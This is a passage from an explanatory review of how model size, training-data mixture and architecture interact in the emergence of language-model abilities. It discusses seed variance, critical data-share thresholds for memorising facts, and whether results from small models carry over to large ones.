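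They found that looped models had a similar advantage when combining memorised facts, such as naming the teacher of a person's instructor. Each question linked three facts, and the models trained on different shares of the possible questions. Looped models needed fewer distinct examples than an ordinary six-layer model before they could answer new questions. When all the models saw the same 120,000 examples, those with more passes learned in fewer steps and reached higher accuracy. This is early emergence within a training run at a fixed number of parameters, although each step with four passes uses about four times as much compute.

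## Do size, data and architecture depend on one another?

Looping reduced the number of distinct examples that Zhu and colleagues' models needed, so the effects of design and data depended on each other. If this is common, how much of an ability comes from the data depends on the model's size and design.

### What an interaction looks like

Testing whether size and data quality interact requires at least four models: a small and a large one trained on ordinary text, and a small and a large one trained on better text. The scores below are invented and are for a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where random guessing would average 25%.

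| Pattern | Small, plain text | Small, better text | Large, plain text | Large, better text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 30% | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Size and text replace each other | 25% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| The ability requires both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Size and text strengthen each other | 30% | 40% | 45% | 70% |

The interaction is the gain from better text in the large model minus the gain in the small one. It is zero in the top row. When size and text substitute for each other, it is negative (2 − 25 = −23 points), because a model that already has one gains little from the other. In the last two rows it is positive, at 25 and 15 points.

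Many experiments start from a small model trained on plain text and change one input at a time, so they fill in only the first three columns. If the ability requires both inputs, these experiments will find no effect from either one.

The scoring rule can also create an interaction. Suppose better text and a larger model each raise the chance of getting a token right by 0.2, starting from 0.5. The per-token effects add up, but under exact match on a five-token answer, better text raises the score by 14 points in the small model and 42 in the large one. An interaction is more convincing if it also appears in a continuous score.

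### Persian questions needed PaLM's text and its size

Wei and colleagues concluded that Persian question answering required both a large enough model and suitable training data, because PaLM 62B beat chance while PaLM 8B and two larger models trained on different text did not.

These results match the row for an ability that requires both, but they would also occur if size and text could replace each other. Suppose an ability appears whenever the number of parameters, in billions, times the percentage of relevant text is at least 20. One researcher compares 2B and 10B models trained on 1% and 4% relevant text. The products are 2, 8, 10 and 40, so only the large model with the richer text succeeds, and the ability seems to require both. Another compares 2B and 20B models trained on 1% and 10% relevant text. The products are 2, 20, 20 and 200, so either a larger model or richer text is enough.

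So "required" applies only to the model sizes and data mixtures that researchers tested. An 8B model trained on much more Persian might have passed. Researchers would need to test many sizes with many mixtures to find out whether size and data can substitute for each other. PaLM has only three sizes, all trained on one mixture.

### Emergence as a probability

The PaLM comparison also relies on one training run at each size, as most results from 2022 did. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed.

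In the addition task, the model wrote its answer backwards, with hints showing which digits belonged together. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so the model had to apply the procedure to longer numbers than those in its training data. One series of models had 8 attention heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers, and another had 6 layers and between 1 and 12 heads per layer. Each size was trained with 200 random seeds.

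At many sizes, some models did well on the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other. Beyond those sizes, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a larger size, once successes outnumbered failures.

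This suggests that there are two emergence thresholds, a minimum size below which no run succeeds and a larger size at which most runs do. Someone who trains one model per size will usually find a threshold between the two, and its exact position depends partly on chance. With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could pick some seeds that gave a sharp jump and others that gave a nearly straight line.

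The minimum size is also easy to overestimate. If 10% of runs succeed at some size, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Even with ten seeds per size, the Pythia experiments could miss an ability that a small model sometimes learns.

Exact-match scoring did not cause the split. Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, the highest token loss in each answer averaged over the test, and the runs still formed two clusters.

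In a second task, the model receives two numbers and has to count from one to the other. The team trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. One-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the training length but failed at the longer one. With two layers and 8 heads, about three-quarters of the 250 runs succeeded at the longer length. The task therefore required more than one layer, at least with this training data. The team did not check whether other examples would have helped a one-layer model.

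More parameters did not always help on the counting task either. In four-layer models, average accuracy fell and then recovered as width increased. It fell because models became less likely to succeed, though those that did succeed kept getting better.

### More questions or a larger model

Training a full language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They assigned new random values to the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. The main comparisons used 80 different resets per condition.

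When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most 0.5B models scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. At 10%, some still scored near 0% while the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 of the 0.5B models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5B model reached that level in every run at 10%. Adding more questions to the mixture and using a larger model therefore had the same effect, so one may be able to replace the other.

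However, guessing gets 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model did not answer with one of the four letters. Success in this experiment depended largely on recovering the answer format. The models had learned to answer such questions before the reset, and none fully regained its old score. The results are good evidence about how reliably a damaged model relearns to give valid answers, but much weaker evidence about how a new model learns the subjects.

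The comparison between sizes is also confounded. The 1.5B model made five passes through its mixture and the 0.5B model only two, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from the extra training. The comparison between mixtures does not have this problem, because the 0.5B models all made two passes.

The split at 10% remained when the team measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and it was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 runs, however, had a single smooth peak. Du and colleagues found that MMLU performance begins to rise once pre-training loss falls to a certain level. Near such a threshold, though, two runs with almost the same loss may differ in whether they can do the task.

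### A larger model can be more consistently wrong

Zhao and colleagues also trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fit both rules. The rest of the data consisted of statements to copy, and the team varied how many of these had a clause in the middle. Such statements favour the correct rule.

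When 10% of the statements had a clause in the middle, average accuracy on the decisive test sentences rose from near 0% to about 80%. But some runs scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements had a clause in the middle, some runs learned the wrong rule.

At a share of 90%, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra layers made a model more likely to follow one rule consistently, though sometimes the wrong one. A researcher who trained only one model at each depth could easily have got a six-layer model that scored 0% and concluded that depth was harmful.

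### How common must a fact be?

These experiments tested only a few mixtures. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, varied model size and data share more finely. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary educational web pages. They then asked models with the Pythia architecture to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

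In one study, models of 14M to 410M parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up between 10% and 40% of the text, depending on the run. At each share, models below a critical size memorized almost none of the biographies, and above that size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text.

At a fixed model size, there was also a critical share of biographies in the training text. A 70M model memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the text, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so it does not depend on requiring an exact answer.

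Longer training barely helped below the critical share. Gu and colleagues trained the 70M model on 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the usual amount, with biographies making up 20% of the mixture. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none of them. Du and colleagues' long runs showed that extra training can compensate for small size in many cases, but apparently it can't when the material makes up too little of a small model's training mixture.

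The explanation treats the model as having limited storage, which training fills with whatever lowers the total loss most. If biographies make up a share *r* of the text, then

total loss = *r* × (loss on biographies) + (1 − *r*) × (loss on web text)

Let *M* be the model's capacity, which grows roughly in proportion to its parameters, and suppose the loss on web text falls as *A*/*M*^*α*. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then saves (1 − *r*) × *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1). Spending it on biographies saves *r* × *p*, where *p* is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. A small model still has a lot to learn about ordinary text, so the first saving is larger and the biographies get nothing. As *M* grows, the gains from web text shrink until the biographies are the better use of capacity. For a small share, this happens at about

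critical share ∝ 1 / (*p* × *M*^(*α*+1))

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 10,000 biographies that occurred at very different rates, and found the rarest group that each model could recall with 80% accuracy. The minimum rate for this accuracy was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how loss on web text fell with size, which is reasonably close.

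An exponent of 1.152 implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, and that doubling how often a fact appears lets a model about 45% smaller learn it. Along this boundary, size and data can substitute for each other, as in the invented example with a product of 20.

Sometimes a small model even learned more from fewer facts. A 410M model trained with 1.28 million biographies remembered almost none of them, even at a share of 30%. The team then threw some of the biographies away, so that the remaining ones came up more often:

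| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|
| 100% | near 0% |
| 62.5% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Deleting almost half of the biographies raised recall from almost zero to nearly 40%. A much larger model could presumably have learned the full set, so the deletion would have reduced what it learned. Which text is better can therefore depend on model size, and Gu and colleagues warn that a good mixture for a large model may be a poor one for a small model.

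Most of the thresholds above concern shares of 10% or more, but Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent open model family. Real collections also mix easy and difficult material with different thresholds, which would blur any jump. For a rough check on real facts, the team used monthly visits to Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed to be learned generally fell as models got larger, at a different rate in each family. The team also found similar jumps when small models learned to calculate the slope between two points, so the pattern is not confined to memorised facts.

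### Why rare tasks suit larger models

The storage argument assumes that training finds the best use of a model's capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during training. They began with a simple network that learns 32 regression tasks at once, some much more common than others. Each task has several features, and the network can store at most one feature per unit of width.

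They proved that the best network stores the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task times the share of the task that the feature explains. Suppose there are two tasks, each with features worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Task | Frequency | Utilities of its features |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 |
| Rare | 10% | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 |

A network of width 3 uses all its capacity on the common task, and a width of 4 is needed to learn any of the rare one. But if the rare task's frequency doubles to 20%, its best feature has a utility of 0.12, while the utility of the common task's weakest feature drops to 0.08. The network of width 3 then learns part of the rare task, so doubling the frequency has the same effect as widening the network.

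A second mechanism is that wider networks forget less of a rare task between examples. Huang and colleagues held the rare task back for 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented all the missing examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it.

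The team then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4M to 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and mixed in examples of two tasks that ordinary text almost never contains. In one, the model compares two arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order. In the other, it treats the symbols as numbers and adds them, wrapping around like hours on a clock. The rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

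Larger models learned both tasks with less frequent examples and did better on pairs of symbols that were not in the training data. On the addition task, within the range tested, only models that were both larger and trained on frequent examples went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones. Models learned the comparison task less well when examples came in large groups far apart than when the same number arrived steadily.

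The team looked for interference by comparing the direction in which each batch pushed certain neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 1B model, the direction from ordinary text was almost at right angles to the task direction, with an average similarity below 0.0001. In the 20M model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task.

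These experiments may explain why a small model can fail at a task it has enough parameters to do, but they don't show how long the failure would last. Training the simple networks up to ten times longer did not help, but Huang and colleagues did not test language models trained far past the usual length, as many recent small models are. They also point out that raising a task's frequency might teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

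### Do improvements found in small models hold in large ones?

Researchers usually test new architectures and training data on small models because they take less compute to train. If the effect of a change depends on model size, these tests can overstate or understate how much it would help a larger model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this for architecture. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older recurrent design, with about 1.6M to 29M parameters. For each level of loss, they asked how many times more compute the LSTM needed than the transformer. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *a*₁/*C*^*b*₁ for the LSTM and *a*₂/*C*^*b*₂ for the transformer, where *C* is compute, then

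compute saved = *k* × *C*^(*b*₂/*b*₁ − 1)

where *C* is the transformer's compute and *k* is a constant. The saving stays the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with compute if the transformer's exponent is larger.

The transformer's exponent was larger, and its advantage rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. By contrast, an early transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, although they differed in activation functions, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The newer components saved a similar, fairly small amount of compute at every scale tested.

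The second result matters more for comparing GPT-3 with today's small models, because GPT-3 was already a transformer. It suggests that ordinary refinements to the design carry over from small models to large ones, but that they are too modest to explain a 40-fold or 100-fold reduction in size. The study did not include designs that change more, such as looped models.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from the changes they tested partly overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold saving. Combining separately measured gains to explain why a small model does so well will therefore probably overestimate their total effect.

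Their larger claims rely on a long extrapolation. They estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 scale, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train a 29M model on 20 tokens per parameter. A small error in the exponents would change the estimate a lot, as would better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have looked for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results and reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in the exponents contributed very little. A controlled comparison is better evidence than a fit to historical models, in which compute, data and design changed together, but this comparison used only tiny models.

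History may also say more about what researchers were looking for than about what is possible in small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, and illustrates the extreme case with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*. But it adds that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger and larger models. If they had put the same effort into small models, they might have found different improvements.

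A poorly tuned experiment can also make size look more important than it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. If a researcher tries four random combinations, the chance that at least one comes close is about 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. Part of the small model's disadvantage would then come from poorly tuned settings.

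After about 256 combinations per size, the losses of models with 4M to 34M parameters followed a regular curve that predicted the loss of a 268M model well, but no such curve was visible after only four. The search is practical because small runs take so little compute. An estimated 65,536 runs at 4M parameters take as much as one run at 1B.

They applied the method to an old question about transformers, whether to normalise the numbers before or after each block of computation. Normalising before was better at the sizes they tested, up to 134M parameters, and much easier to tune. For far larger models, they predicted that normalising before would stay better if both designs approach the same lowest loss, but that normalising after would eventually become better if each design can have its own lowest loss. Even careful small experiments may therefore not show which of two designs is better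 at large scale.

Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model. When the training text changes, equal loss no longer implies equal ability, so a small model's loss is weak evidence of which text will be best for a large one. Gu and colleagues' thresholds also mean that a model below the critical size may learn nothing from a useful source, and a developer who tests the source on that model will wrongly reject it.

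*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares benchmark scores of 63 released models from 16 families and reports that reasoning and truthfulness trade off against each other below a certain size and improve together above it. That size varies between families, which the paper attributes to data, architecture and training, but the study's design is too weak to establish this. The headline correlation of −0.989 comes from only eight Pythia models, and any two scores that move steadily in opposite directions as models grow will give a correlation close to −1. Amin also concedes that the comparison between two Qwen generations, a main piece of the evidence about data, cannot separate the effect of data from that of other changes in training.

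### What size does that targeted data does not

In controlled experiments, most gains from better text are narrow. Renduchintala and Bhatia needed a separate set of documents for each grammatical construction, and one construction did not improve. Increasing a model's size tends to make it more reliable at many tasks at once, and its developers do not need to know in advance which tasks will improve.

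Differences in reliability compound across abilities. Suppose a model needs ten abilities and learns each one independently with a probability of 70%. It will learn all ten about 3% of the time. A larger model that learns each with a probability of 95% will learn all ten about 60% of the time. Real abilities are not independent, so the true gap could be smaller, but a small model that succeeds on one test may still lack many abilities that a larger one would have.

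Developers also cannot make every kind of text more frequent, because the shares of the training text add up to 100%. When Gu and colleagues raised the biographies to 30% of a 410M model's training text, its average score on five other tests fell by about two percentage points, and it still remembered almost no biographies. A larger model can learn rarer material without reducing the share of anything else. This is probably the best argument for treating size as the main cause of broad ability, even where better text can replace size for a particular skill.

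The argument is weaker against broad improvements. Removing junk and duplicates raises the share of every kind of useful text at once. The DataComp-LM filter halved the training a 7B model needed to reach a given score on MMLU, which covers many subjects, and Canon layers raised the average score on 13 tests.

Size also cannot make up for something the training data hardly contains. Wei and colleagues note that models of any size might never learn tasks far from anything in their training data. Llama-3 70B's near-chance score on sentences with a reflexive pronoun at the front may be a small example of this.
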